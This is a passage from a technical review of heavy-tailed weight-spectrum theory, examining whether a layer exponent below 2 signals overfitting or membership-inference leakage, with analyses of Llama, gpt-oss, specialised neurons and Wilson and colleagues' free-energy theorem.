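
Layer shape may explain why α and AUC are related on Volkert but not on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues showed that elongated matrices get higher exponents whatever the network has learned. A Volkert network has only 180 inputs, so widening it from 512 to 4,096 units elongates the first layer from about 3:1 to 23:1, which should raise α. A CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, so the same widening makes the first layer less elongated, from 6:1 to 4:3, which should lower α. If wider networks leak more, this alone would push the correlation between α and AUC up on Volkert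 and down on CIFAR-10. Nobody has tested this explanation, but correcting the exponents for shape would be an easy way to do it.

### Stable rank and the size of the network

Stable rank had the highest correlation with AUC on CIFAR-10 (0.87) and nearly tied with α on Volkert (0.60). It is high when a layer spreads its strength over many directions, whereas a very heavy-tailed layer concentrates its strength in a few. If concentration were a general sign of leakage, both correlations should be negative.

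Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank mainly stands for the size of the network. This is plausible, because stable rank depends on size even before training. For an N by M matrix of independent random weights it is about

NM / (√N + √M)²

which for a square matrix is a quarter of the width. A hidden layer of 512 units therefore starts at about 128 and one of 4,096 units at about 1,024.

Other work has linked model size to leakage. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding parameters makes membership inference easier in a form of linear regression with more parameters than training examples. Carlini and colleagues observed the same trend in image classifiers. Size would also explain why Preen and Smith's networks with high stable rank were more accurate on test data (correlations of 0.73 and 0.57). That result is surprising if high stable rank means weak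 regularisation, as it does in HT-SR.

Size may not be the whole explanation. In *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019), limiting stable rank during training reduced memorisation of random labels. This fits Yunis's finding that networks trained on random labels have higher effective rank. The architecture stayed the same in both cases, so memorisation probably has some connection to the number of directions a layer uses.

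The difference matters to an auditor because larger networks don't always leak more. In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022) found that wider networks could be more accurate and more private than narrow ones if training stopped early enough. If stable rank only reflects size, it would wrongly flag such networks as leaking more.

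A spectral measure combined with the generalisation gap predicted AUC much better than it predicted the low-false-positive score, which captures the type of leakage that matters most for privacy. The logarithm of stable rank and the gap together explained 82% of the variance in AUC on CIFAR-10 and 62% on Volkert. The log α-norm and the gap together explained 19% of the variance in the logarithm of the low-false-positive score on CIFAR-10 and 16% on Volkert.

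### Why these results don't test the boundary at 2

Preen and Smith's correlations cover the whole range of α, so a drop from 5 to 3 counts as much as a drop from 2.5 to 1.5. They did not compare networks with α below 2 to networks with α above 2. Using one value per network also obscures this boundary, because averaging can hide a very heavy-tailed layer. The ten-unit output layer has an unreliable exponent and is one of two weight matrices in the shallowest network but one of nine in the deepest, so if the average included it, it would affect some networks far more than others.

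A rank correlation may also be unsuitable, because HT-SR associates both very low and very high exponents with poor generalisation. The digit network in the grokking experiments generalised poorly at both extremes. If leakage is also high at both extremes and low in between, the correlation could be close to zero even though α is highly informative about leakage. Preen and Smith acknowledge that they considered only monotonic relationships.

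Their networks were simple and used no dropout or data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting that can also greatly reduce leakage. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a standard recipe, and LiRA identified 10.3% of training records at a false-positive rate of 0.001. Adding dropout, more augmentation and stronger weight decay cut this to 2.7%, while test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%. A relationship between α and leakage in unprotected networks may not hold in networks trained with these measures.

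Relying on a single attack is another weakness. When Jebreel and colleagues repeated training 12 times with different random seeds, LiRA flagged 18,132 images at least once at this false-positive rate, but only 2,748 of them (15.2%) in every run. This is only a limited problem for Preen and Smith, because they used the share of members identified, which varied much less between runs than the set of flagged images did. In Jebreel and colleagues' standard networks, the share's standard deviation was only about 0.6 percentage points.

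Membership inference also covers only part of what people mean by memorisation. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that the success of these attacks did not correlate with how easily an attacker could extract training text from a model. A measure that perfectly predicted the success of membership inference might therefore still miss models that reproduce their training data.

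Preen and Smith did not test their predictions on networks or datasets left out of their analysis. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) did this for an alternative measure based on losses in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*. They find the loss that only 0.1% of training examples exceed, then calculate the share of test examples that exceed it. Across ten image-classification architectures and four datasets, this share explained 94% of the variance in the low-false-positive score, compared with 68% for the accuracy gap. The typical error barely changed for architectures left out of the fit (0.038 against 0.036) but rose to 0.064 for datasets left out.

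α therefore has to outperform more than the generalisation gap, which is a weak baseline. A secure research facility has the training data, so it can compute Dodd and colleagues' measure without any reference networks. The tail exponent would be most useful to someone who has downloaded a model without its data. That person needs a reliable threshold, because they may have no similar networks to compare the model with.

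### An experiment that would test the threshold

The digit network from the grokking experiments is a good candidate, because its exponents move from well above 2 to well below it while its size stays the same. Researchers could train a few hundred copies, each on a different random sample of images, and save them at many points during training. Each copy could serve in turn as the target, with the others as reference networks. At each saved point, they would run LiRA, record α for each layer, and check for short tails and correlation traps.

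They would also have to compare networks with similar training and test losses. After the collapse, the digit network classifies nearly all its training images correctly but only about half of new ones. An auditor who guesses "member" for every correctly classified image would identify almost all members and wrongly flag half of the non-members, which gives an AUC of about 0.75. This leakage follows from the accuracy gap, whatever the spectrum looks like, so finding it would not show that α adds any information.

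If 2 is a real boundary, leakage at a given loss should rise noticeably once a layer's exponent falls below it. If leakage changes smoothly across 2, the exponent might still help rank networks, but the threshold would be arbitrary. Many of the networks close to the boundary would come from runs with weight decay, where the average exponent levelled off near 2. The researchers could then fix a rule in advance, such as flagging any network with a layer whose exponent is below 2, and count its false alarms and misses on new architectures and datasets.

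## Very heavy-tailed layers in pretrained models

Researchers can check how rare α < 2 is in working networks without training anything, because thousands of finished networks are free to download.

### The 2019 survey of pretrained networks

In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Martin and Mahoney summarise the tail exponents of nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 pretrained architectures. Between 70% and 80% had α between 2 and 4, and 10–20% had α below 2. That makes roughly 1,000 to 2,000 very heavy-tailed matrices in networks published as working models.

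They did not treat these matrices as overfitted, because they still believed at the time that a smaller α was better. They ended by asking whether anyone could tell from the weights alone that a network is overtrained, and called this a much harder question. They left it open, so they probably did not think α < 2 was the answer.

A rule that flags every network with at least one exponent below 2 would flag too many to be useful if low exponents occurred at random. If 10% of matrices fell below 2, a network with 50 matrices would have a 99.5% chance of being flagged. In practice, low exponents probably cluster in certain networks, so the rule would flag fewer of them. Readers can't tell from the survey whether the flagged networks are the weaker ones, because Martin and Mahoney credit the percentages to unpublished results and don't break them down by network.

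The share of whole layers with exponents below 2 may also be smaller than 10–20%, because the survey counts every slice of a convolutional layer separately. Many of these slices are small, which makes their exponents imprecise, and the paper notes that some convolutional layers have especially low values.

Low exponents sound much rarer in later papers from the same school. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, write that networks that generalise well have an α of about 2 or more in every or nearly every layer. *SETOL* reports exponents below 2 only "very infrequently", although some occur in large production models such as Llama. These statements are compatible with the survey if small convolutional slices account for most of its low exponents. Counting the survey's low exponents by matrix type and size would show whether they do.

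### Llama and gpt-oss

*SETOL* compares two older language models, Falcon-40b and Llama-65b. Many of Llama's layers have exponents above 6, which the theory treats as underfitted, and a few have exponents below 2. But Llama also has more layers than Falcon with exponents close to 2, the theory's ideal value. *SETOL* suggests that Llama's very heavy-tailed layers compensate for its underfitted ones and that the model performs worse as a result. This is possible, but we can't tell from the distribution of exponents whether one layer compensates for another. A better test would be to train the underfitted layers further and see whether the low exponents rise.

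*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* examines gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two reasoning models whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. It plots the distribution of α for each model and describes the number of layers with α below 2 as "significant and unusual". It also reports correlation traps in both models and suggests that these anomalies may hurt performance in unpredictable ways. In their follow-up, Prakash and Martin plot the number of traps in each layer of both models. They call these plots exploratory and propose using them to choose layers for behavioural tests.

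The evidence therefore consists of exponents and trap counts. The first paper doesn't test whether the models reproduce training text, whether an auditor can identify their training data, or whether the flagged layers do any harm. Its text also doesn't give the number and types of layers with exponents below 2, or the models used as the standard for "unusual". Its abstract nevertheless groups gpt-oss with the collapsed digit and addition networks as a case of "similar pathologies". Those networks had lost test accuracy, but nobody has shown a comparable loss in gpt-oss.

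Early impressions of the models' quality are inconclusive. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a review from just after the release, calls them clearly good in the reasoning domains they target. It also relays reports of poor tool use and says the models have very little world knowledge. Limited knowledge is not an obvious symptom of memorisation, since a model that had stored an unusual amount of training text might well have more factual knowledge than its rivals. The review also warns that many users may have configured the models incorrectly.

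### Whether the design of gpt-oss could distort the fit

Both models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small matrix, called the router, that selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the larger model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion (4.4%) for each token. The smaller has 24 layers and uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters (17%).

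A "layer" in this sense contains many weight matrices, so the number of exponents below 2 depends on how the software handles the experts. The experts will dominate the distribution if the software fits each one separately, but skipping them will leave out most of the model's parameters.

Pooling the experts' eigenvalues could create a heavy tail that no single expert has. Suppose one expert's eigenvalues run from 1 to 4, and a second expert has a spectrum of the same shape but weights ten times as large. The second expert's eigenvalues run from 100 to 400, so the pooled set runs from 1 to 400 and may have a low α. Joining the experts into one long matrix could instead raise α, because elongated matrices tend to get higher values. The router is a problem either way, because it has one row per expert, which limits the number of eigenvalues available for the fit.

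*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* doesn't say which of these methods it used. Even a perfect fit could be hard to interpret, because each expert learns from only some of the training tokens, so a low α might reflect a narrow speciality. Comparing frequently used experts with rarely used ones would help to test this.

The storage format is less likely to lower α. The models use MXFP4, which stores each weight in four bits and gives every block of 32 weights a shared scale factor. Raschka explains in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that this format allows the models to fit on single GPUs. If the rounding errors are small and roughly independent, they add about the same amount to every eigenvalue, so the small ones grow proportionally more. For example, adding 0.1 to eigenvalues of 100 and 1 reduces their ratio from 100 to 91. This narrower spread slightly raises α.

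Misreading the format would be more serious. If software treated the packed codes as ordinary numbers, it would analyse a matrix that the model never uses. The codes would all be zero or positive, and their large average alone would look like a correlation trap. There is no sign that this happened, but repeating the analysis on fully unpacked weights would rule it out.

### Low exponents as a sign of specialisation

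Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, interpret low exponents in language models differently. To study how models predict rare tokens, they examined the neurons (hidden units) in the last feed-forward layer of five models. They fixed each neuron's output at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss on rare tokens, using a sample of 25,088 tokens. In Pythia-410M, about 1.7% of the neurons had far more influence on this loss than the rest.

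Some of these influential neurons make rare tokens more likely ("boost" neurons) and others make them less likely ("suppress" neurons). Liu and colleagues computed a spectrum from the weights of each group and compared it with the spectrum of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives their reported exponents, with models ordered by width (the length of each neuron's weight vector).

| Model | Width | Boost neurons | Suppress neurons | Random neurons |
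|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 6.37 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2.12 | 1.57 | 6.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 3.80 | 3.43 | 7.56 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 3.30 | 1.84 | 8.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 2.01 | 1.68 | 9.33 |

They interpret the lower exponents as a sign that these neurons have specialised in a particular function. Their follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), extends the comparison to Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and again finds lower exponents in the influential neurons. According to that paper, HT-SR predicts exponents below 2 for specialised neurons. Under *SETOL*, an exponent below 2 in a layer would indicate overfitting.

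The values below 2 in the table may not be below 2 on WeightWatcher's scale. The formula in both papers leaves out the 1 that WeightWatcher adds. If Liu and colleagues used the formula as printed, the lowest exponent, 1.57, corresponds to an α of 2.57, and none of the groups is very heavy-tailed. The spectra also describe small groups of neurons, not whole layers. Elsewhere in the first paper the groups contain 50 neurons, and if these do too, each spectrum has at most 50 eigenvalues. That makes the exponents imprecise, but not imprecise enough to explain the difference between 1.68 and 9.33.

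A simpler explanation is that neurons with the same function have similar weights. Liu and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 XL, the average similarity was 0.095 among suppress neurons and 0.009 among random ones. For 50 vectors of equal length with average similarity c, the largest eigenvalue is at least 1 + 49c times the average eigenvalue. This lower bound is 5.7 times the average for the suppress neurons and 1.4 times for the random ones. A few shared directions dominate because they are useful, as in the addition network at peak accuracy.

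The difference in exponent between specialised and random neurons tends to grow with model width, mostly because the random neurons' exponents rise. A group of 50 neurons forms a matrix with an aspect ratio of about 10:1 in Pythia-70M and 32:1 in GPT-2 XL, and exponents are biased upwards in elongated matrices, which would produce such a rise. The table is therefore weak evidence that wider models specialise more.

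Specialisation and memorisation can also occur together. Liu and colleagues speculate that the most influential neurons work as a memory for rare patterns in language. A neuron that helps a model recall a name from a single document, for example, would be both specialised and involved in memorisation. The results show that lower exponents can come from neurons with an identifiable function, but they don't rule out memorisation, because Liu and colleagues did not test whether these neurons store particular training passages.

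### Why comparisons between models can mislead

Calling the exponents of gpt-oss unusual implies a comparison with other models, and such comparisons can be very misleading. Martin and Mahoney found this when they analysed about 150 networks from a 2020 contest on predicting how well networks generalise. Task 1 used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and Task 2 used classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers. The networks came in groups whose members had the same depth and differed mainly in batch size, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

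For each network, they averaged α over the layers, leaving out values of 8 or more, and compared the result with test accuracy. The table gives Kendall's τ, which rates the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative value means networks with lower scores on the measure tend to have higher accuracy.

| Group | Layers | Average α | α weighted by log of largest eigenvalue | Log of largest eigenvalue |
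|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2, 6xx | 7 | −0.25 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| Task 2, 9xx | 10 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.47 |
| Task 2, 10xx | 10 | −0.67 | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| Task 2, 2xx | 13 | −0.74 | −0.75 | 0.01 |
| Task 1, average of six groups | 4–9 | −0.41 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

In all ten groups, networks with lower α were more accurate, as HT-SR predicts. But when Martin and Mahoney combined all the Task 2 networks, higher α went with higher accuracy. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

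Suppose two shallow networks have average exponents of 3.0 and 3.2 and accuracies of 94% and 93%, while two deep ones have exponents of 4.0 and 4.2 and accuracies of 96% and 95%. At each depth, the network with the lower exponent is more accurate. But both deep networks have higher exponents and higher accuracies than the shallow ones, because depth raises both.

The weighted measure in the fourth column removed the reversal in Task 2, and Martin and Mahoney think this explains its success in earlier comparisons of published models. It was much less useful in Task 1, where it barely tracked accuracy in most groups and correlated with it in the wrong direction in one (τ = 0.70). It also has no boundary at 2. In the 2019 paper, the most accurate of the listed ResNet classifiers scored −1.74, because the logarithm is negative when the largest eigenvalue is below 1.

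Language models differ in many more ways than the contest networks did. Llama-65b and gpt-oss-120b have different depths, designs and training data, so a difference in α between them could come from any of these. Even the two gpt-oss models differ in depth. A more informative comparison would use versions of one model that differ only in how long they trained or how strongly training penalised large weights.

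In the contest's Task 2 group labelled 9xx, networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy, which Martin and Mahoney take as a sign of overtraining. The networks with lower test accuracy tended to have higher α, the opposite of what we would expect if overtraining had pushed α too low. This is the direction HT-SR's original rule predicts, and it held in 14 of the 15 possible pairs, though the settings listed for the group allow only six networks.

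Exponents in the contest were often larger than in well-trained models, so these networks may have overfitted without any layer's exponent falling below 2. That would not contradict the claim that layers with exponents below 2 are overfitted, but it would add to the evidence from random labels that models can overfit without low exponents.

### How training and pruning methods treat low exponents

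Some methods already use α to decide how to train or shrink language models, and they treat a low α as a sign of a well-trained layer. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) gives each layer its own learning rate, which controls how much its weights change at each step. It gives lower rates to layers with heavy tails, such as the attention query and key matrices, and higher rates to the feed-forward layers and the embedding, which have lighter tails, so that their training can catch up.

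*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) describes the same use of spectral measures to find undertrained layers, both for setting learning rates and for pruning (deleting weights to make a model smaller). These pruning methods delete fewer weights from heavy-tailed layers because they assume those layers contain more of what the model has learned. Under that assumption, a layer at 1.7 should lose fewer weights than one at 2.1, contrary to HT-SR's newer rule.

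The success of layer-wise learning rates can't show which view is right, because a lower rate makes sense both for a layer that has finished learning and for one that has started to overfit. Pruning could be a better test. If very heavy-tailed layers mostly contain memorised detail, deleting more of their weights should do little harm on new text, and might even help. If they contain general knowledge, it should do more harm than deleting the same share from other layers. Hu and colleagues improved the pruning of LLaMA-7B, but their result doesn't answer this because it came from changing how much to delete across the whole model.

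The results on learning rates suggest that a fair comparison should be between layers of the same type. If query and key matrices usually have heavier tails than feed-forward layers, a low exponent is less surprising in a query matrix than in a feed-forward one. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* uses the Hill estimator, so its exponents may not match WeightWatcher's.

### What one layer at α = 1.7 tells a practitioner

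If a layer in a pretrained language model has a fitted α of 1.7, the first step is to check the fit, since a short tail or a few outliers could produce this value. If the fit is sound, the layer's dominant directions could encode a general rule, a specialised function or memorised examples, or they could be a side effect of the optimiser.

Overfitting may not be the most likely explanation for an α below 2. Suppose that 15% of the matrices in published models (the middle of the range in the 2019 survey) have α below 2, and that 5% of all matrices are overfitted. The 5% is invented, because nobody knows the true figure. Even if every overfitted matrix had α below 2, only a third of the matrices with α below 2 would be overfitted. The proportion would be smaller if some overfitted matrices had higher exponents, as those in the networks trained on random labels did.

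A change in the exponent would be more informative than its value. Suppose the same layer's exponent fell from 2.4 to 1.7 when the practitioner fine-tuned the model on a small set of company documents. That would be a good reason to check whether the model now repeats passages from those documents or performs worse on other text. If the exponent was already 1.7 before fine-tuning, the low value came from the original training. It would not justify retraining the layer or rejecting the model without evidence of a problem in the model's behaviour.

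## A theory that derives the best tail heaviness

A theory of how heavy a tail should be would help a practitioner who finds a layer at α = 1.7. *SETOL* puts the limit at α = 2. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Joseph Wilson and colleagues, including Michael Mahoney, instead start from a statistical measure of a network's quality and work out which spectrum gives the best value. The optimum they find mostly concerns the overall size of the weights, which α does not measure.

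### A free energy computed from the weights

Bayesian statisticians often judge a model by its marginal likelihood. This is the probability the model assigns to the training labels, averaged over the weights that seemed plausible before training. The negative logarithm of this probability is the free energy, so a lower free energy means a better model.

Computing the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues show that the last layer's weights are enough if the network fits its training labels exactly, the error is squared error, and the last layer uses the smallest weights that achieve the fit. Apart from terms that are the same for all networks trained on the same data, the free energy is then

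F = λ/(2m) · Tr(WᵀW) − 1/(2m) · log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ)

where m is the number of outputs. In this formula λ is not an eigenvalue. It expresses how small the weights were expected to be before training, and a larger λ means smaller weights. The eigenvalues here are those of WᵀW, which are N times those of X. The first term is λ/2 times their average, and the second is minus half the average of their logarithms.

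The first term penalises large eigenvalues and the second penalises small ones. Scaling up all the weights raises the first term and lowers the second, so one overall size is best. For a given size, the best spectrum is flat. With λ = 1, the first two terms sum to 0.50 for four eigenvalues of 1, and to 1.20 for eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, which have the same average. The free energy therefore penalises layers dominated by one direction, as HT-SR's newer rule does, but the penalty grows gradually and has no threshold.

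For a given layer, F is smallest when λ is 1 divided by the average eigenvalue. F then equals a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. Scaling all the eigenvalues by the same factor doesn't change this ratio, so F measures only how uneven the spectrum is.

### Results for finished models

Wilson and colleagues used this size-free version to compare image classifiers from torchvision, a public library. The table gives Spearman correlations with top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels.

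| Classifiers | Free energy | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout before the last layer, not transformers | −0.71 | 0.58 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.77 |

The correlations in the middle column should be strongly negative, but only the first one is. In the VGG family, which uses dropout, the correlation is 0.81, so models with worse free energy are more accurate. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout stops the last layer from developing complex correlations. For vision transformers, they suspect that dividing the network into a last layer and everything before it is too crude. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the failures and nobody has tested them.

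The positive correlations for α are weak evidence against HT-SR's original rule, because each row pools networks of different designs, and this kind of pooling reversed the trend in the 2020 contest.

For language models, the free energy correlated with accuracy at −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, chance would produce correlations at least this strong, in either direction, about 17% and 10% of the time, respectively. Each family also spans a wide range of sizes, and larger models are usually more accurate, so any measure that changes steadily with size could correlate with accuracy as strongly.

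### The High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution

To work out how F depends on the tail, Wilson and colleagues need a formula for the spectrum of a trained layer. They use the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) distribution, which Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney proposed to describe such spectra in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*.

The eigenvalues of an ordinary random matrix repel each other, meaning that two of them are unlikely to be nearly equal. The formula for their joint probability contains a factor |uᵢ − uⱼ|^b for every pair uᵢ and uⱼ, where b is the strength of the repulsion. *Beta Laguerre ensembles in global regime* (2019) proves that the spectrum converges to the random baseline even if b shrinks as the matrix grows, provided that b times the number of eigenvalues goes to infinity. If this product approaches a finite number κ, the spectrum converges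 to the HTMP distribution, which has no upper edge. The "high temperature" in the name comes from physics, where particles at a high temperature move so much that their repulsion hardly matters.

Hodgkinson and colleagues link weak repulsion to structure in the matrix. A symmetric matrix with no particular structure has the highest possible κ, while a diagonal matrix, whose eigenvectors are fixed in advance, has κ = 0.

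A further parameter, β, sets the scale of the eigenvalues. If γ = M/N is the layer's width divided by its height, the mean and variance are

mean = κ/(2γβ)

variance / mean² = γ(1 + 2/κ)

The second formula, which follows from the moments that Wilson and colleagues derive, doesn't contain β. For a layer of a given shape, κ therefore determines how uneven the spectrum is, and β only rescales the spectrum.

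Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted the distribution to a layer of a miniature AlexNet trained with different batch sizes. The formula with γ = 0.3255 gives the values in the last column.

| Batch size | κ | Variance / mean² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | infinite (random baseline) | 0.33 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 651 |

At a batch size of 5, the layer had lost much of its rank and the network learned poorly. Hodgkinson and colleagues attribute this to over-regularisation, not overfitting. They also say it is too early to draw a precise link between κ and generalisation.

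The two papers describe the effect of κ in opposite ways because they hold different quantities constant. Wilson and colleagues say that raising κ makes the tail heavier. They keep β fixed, so raising κ makes the eigenvalues larger on average. Hodgkinson and colleagues say that a smaller κ means a heavier tail. They rescale the spectrum to keep the mean at 1, so only its unevenness changes. Their convention is closer to what α measures.

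"Heavy-tailed" is also a generous description of HTMP. For large x, its density is proportional to

x^(κ/(2γ) + κ/2 − 1) · e^(−βx)

The exponential factor eventually dominates, so the mean is finite for every κ. When κ is small, the density can look like a power law over a wide range, but the formula has no counterpart to α = 2, where the mean of a pure power law becomes infinite.

### The theorem on optimal heaviness

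Wilson and colleagues define the heaviness of a layer as h = κ/β. For very large matrices whose smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, they prove that

F = λh/(4γ) − ½ log h + terms that don't contain h

The first term rises with h and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives a single best value:

h* = 2γ/λ

They also prove that if h stays at this optimum, F keeps falling as κ rises.

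The mean eigenvalue is h/(2γ), so h is at its optimum when this mean equals 1/λ. Raising κ while keeping h at its optimum therefore makes the spectrum more even without changing its mean. In the limit of infinite κ, the spectrum becomes the random baseline.

The baseline is the spectrum of an untrained layer, which is a strange ideal for a theory of heavy tails. Wilson and colleagues explain that the formula applies only to networks that fit their training data, which untrained networks generally don't. Among networks that do fit, the free energy favours spectra as close to the baseline as possible. On this account, a trained layer has a heavy tail because fitting the data requires one, and a heavier tail than necessary makes the free energy worse.

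### Evidence from training runs

The main test follows networks during training. Wilson and colleagues trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, without dropout or data augmentation. Training accuracy reached 99% by epoch 25, and they treated each later checkpoint as a finished network. They analysed the last layer for CIFAR-100 and a convolutional layer for CIFAR-10, because the last layer for CIFAR-10 has only ten outputs.

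The "test error" here is cross-entropy, which penalises mistakes more when the network is more confident in them. If the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers, it can overfit by this measure without losing accuracy.

The free energy correlated strongly with test error, at 0.927 and 0.984 for the ResNet50 runs and 0.986 and 0.965 for two language models, Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B. The paper doesn't make clear whether the two numbers in each pair belong to different networks or to different versions of the measure, one computed from the actual eigenvalues and one from the fitted HTMP distribution.

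In the vision networks, κ stayed roughly constant while h fell, and test error was lowest when h equalled h*. Wilson and colleagues conclude that h directly measures how much a network underfits or overfits.

### Why the optimum matches the best epoch

Most of that match follows from how they chose λ. The smallest eigenvalue of these layers, τ, was not close to zero, so they used a version of the theorem for the case where β is inversely proportional to τ. If β = c/τ for some constant c, the optimum is

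h* = 2γκ / (λ(κ + 2γc))

The mean eigenvalue is now h/(2γ) + τ. Since τ = c/β = ch/κ, this equals

h(κ + 2γc) / (2γκ)

Substituting h* for h gives exactly 1/λ. As before, the optimum is the point where the mean eigenvalue equals 1/λ.

This result doesn't depend on HTMP and can be derived more simply. If κ is constant and β is inversely proportional to τ, changing τ multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the spectrum keeps its shape. For any spectrum of fixed shape, F is lowest when the mean is 1/λ.

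For the vision networks, Wilson and colleagues set λ to 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error. The optimum then has to fall at that epoch, so the theory would appear to succeed whichever epoch that was. Suppose a layer's mean eigenvalue falls from 4 to 1 during training. If test error is lowest when the mean is 2, then λ = 1/2 and the predicted optimum is a mean of 2. If test error is lowest when the mean is 3, then λ = 1/3 and the predicted optimum is a mean of 3.

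The choice of λ doesn't guarantee a correlation over the whole run, but it makes one more likely. If the mean eigenvalue falls steadily, F falls and then rises, with its lowest point near the chosen epoch. Any test-error curve that also falls and then rises around that epoch will tend to correlate with F.

Weight decay alone could produce a steady fall in the mean. With the reported settings (a learning rate of 0.02, weight decay of 0.0001, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 100 images), it would shrink the weights to about 17% of their size between epochs 25 and 200 if the learning rate stayed constant and the gradients from the data were negligible. The eigenvalues, which depend on squared weights, would fall to about 3%. Gradients from the data would offset some of this shrinkage, but h may still partly reflect how long training has lasted. Weight decay could also explain why the free energy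 of every layer of the CIFAR-100 network had a correlation above 0.9 with test error, because it acts on all the layers at once.

Wilson and colleagues also tried a version that avoids this circularity by recalculating λ at every epoch from the current weights. For the vision networks, the correlation was then very poor. They correctly explain that this choice assumes h is always at its optimum. The choice also removes size from the measure and leaves only unevenness, so the result suggests that the shape of the spectrum was a poor predictor of test error in these networks.

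The language models provide better evidence, because both ways of choosing λ worked. But the models improved steadily during training, so any measure that also changed steadily would correlate with their quality. The results for other layers were also mixed. In Pythia-12B, the free energy of the attention query and key matrices correlated strongly with model quality in the wrong direction across most layers.

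Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose λ after the fact for vision networks, and they leave predicting it in advance to future work. They suggest that this may be possible because the best λ followed a regular pattern across the layers of ResNet50. A fair test would fix λ using one group of networks and then predict the best epoch for others. Until someone does this, people without test data can't use the method to detect when a vision network has started to overfit.

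### Which side of the optimum overfitting lies on

In the vision networks, h falls during training and passes through h*, so it is below the optimum in the epochs after the lowest test error. The overfitted networks therefore appear to have lighter tails than is optimal. If these results supported a lower limit on α, the tails should be heavier than is optimal.

This doesn't contradict the claim about α < 2, because the shape of the spectrum hardly changed. If κ is constant and all the eigenvalues shrink by the same factor, α stays the same. The network could therefore pass from underfitting to overfitting with no change in α.

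In the language models, h stayed close to its optimum while κ rose and test error fell. The free energy tracked test error even with size removed, so the better checkpoints had more even spectra in the last layer. This fits the idea that excessive concentration is harmful, but Wilson and colleagues found no value of κ beyond which further increases did harm.

Wilson and colleagues shuffled all the training labels of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, until it had memorised nearly all of them. The best prediction for any test image is then a 10% probability for each class. Among the checkpoints with at least 99% training accuracy, the one with the lowest test cross-entropy also had the h closest to h*, and the free energy had a correlation of 0.819 with test error. If λ was again chosen from the best epoch, the match is circular here too. Either way, a network can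 have the optimal h after memorising almost its entire training set and learning nothing that carries over to new images, so the optimal h is no evidence that a network hasn't memorised its data.

### Why h and α measure different things

Martin and Mahoney distinguish between measures of scale, such as the size of the largest eigenvalue, and measures of shape, such as α. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) applies the same distinction to language models. Despite its name, Wilson and colleagues' heaviness, h, is a measure of scale when κ is fixed, because doubling all the weights in a layer quadruples h but leaves α unchanged.

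This is a particular problem for the convolutional layer in the CIFAR-10 experiment. In a standard ResNet, a normalisation step after each convolution rescales its output, so doubling the convolution's weights has almost no effect on the network's predictions. The layer's h can therefore change fourfold without making the network better or worse on new images. The size of h may still reflect how training went, but it can't be what makes the network overfit.

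α depends only on the eigenvalues in the tail, whereas the free energy is very sensitive to the smallest ones. Halving every eigenvalue below the median would raise the logarithmic term by 0.17, but it would not change α if the fitted tail lay entirely above the median. Wilson and colleagues also removed the five largest and five smallest eigenvalues of some layers before fitting HTMP, because extreme values made the fit difficult. The five largest may be the most important ones for detecting very heavy tails.

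Finally, h* depends on the layer's shape and on λ, so it differs between layers and networks, while the proposed limit on α is always 2. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless define a normalised heaviness, λκ/(γβ), whose optimum is 2, and relate this to HT-SR's range for good models. But the optimum is 2 only because of how they define the normalised heaviness. In the same passage they also consider λκ/(2γβ), whose optimum is 1, and relate that to a different theory in which the best exponent is 1.

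A real connection between the two theories would have to involve κ, since κ describes the shape of the spectrum. One could generate spectra from HTMP with different values of κ, run WeightWatcher on them, and see which κ gives a fitted α of 2. If free energy or test error changed qualitatively near that κ in trained networks, a separate theory would support the limit at α = 2.

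## What happens when a layer's spectrum is changed by hand

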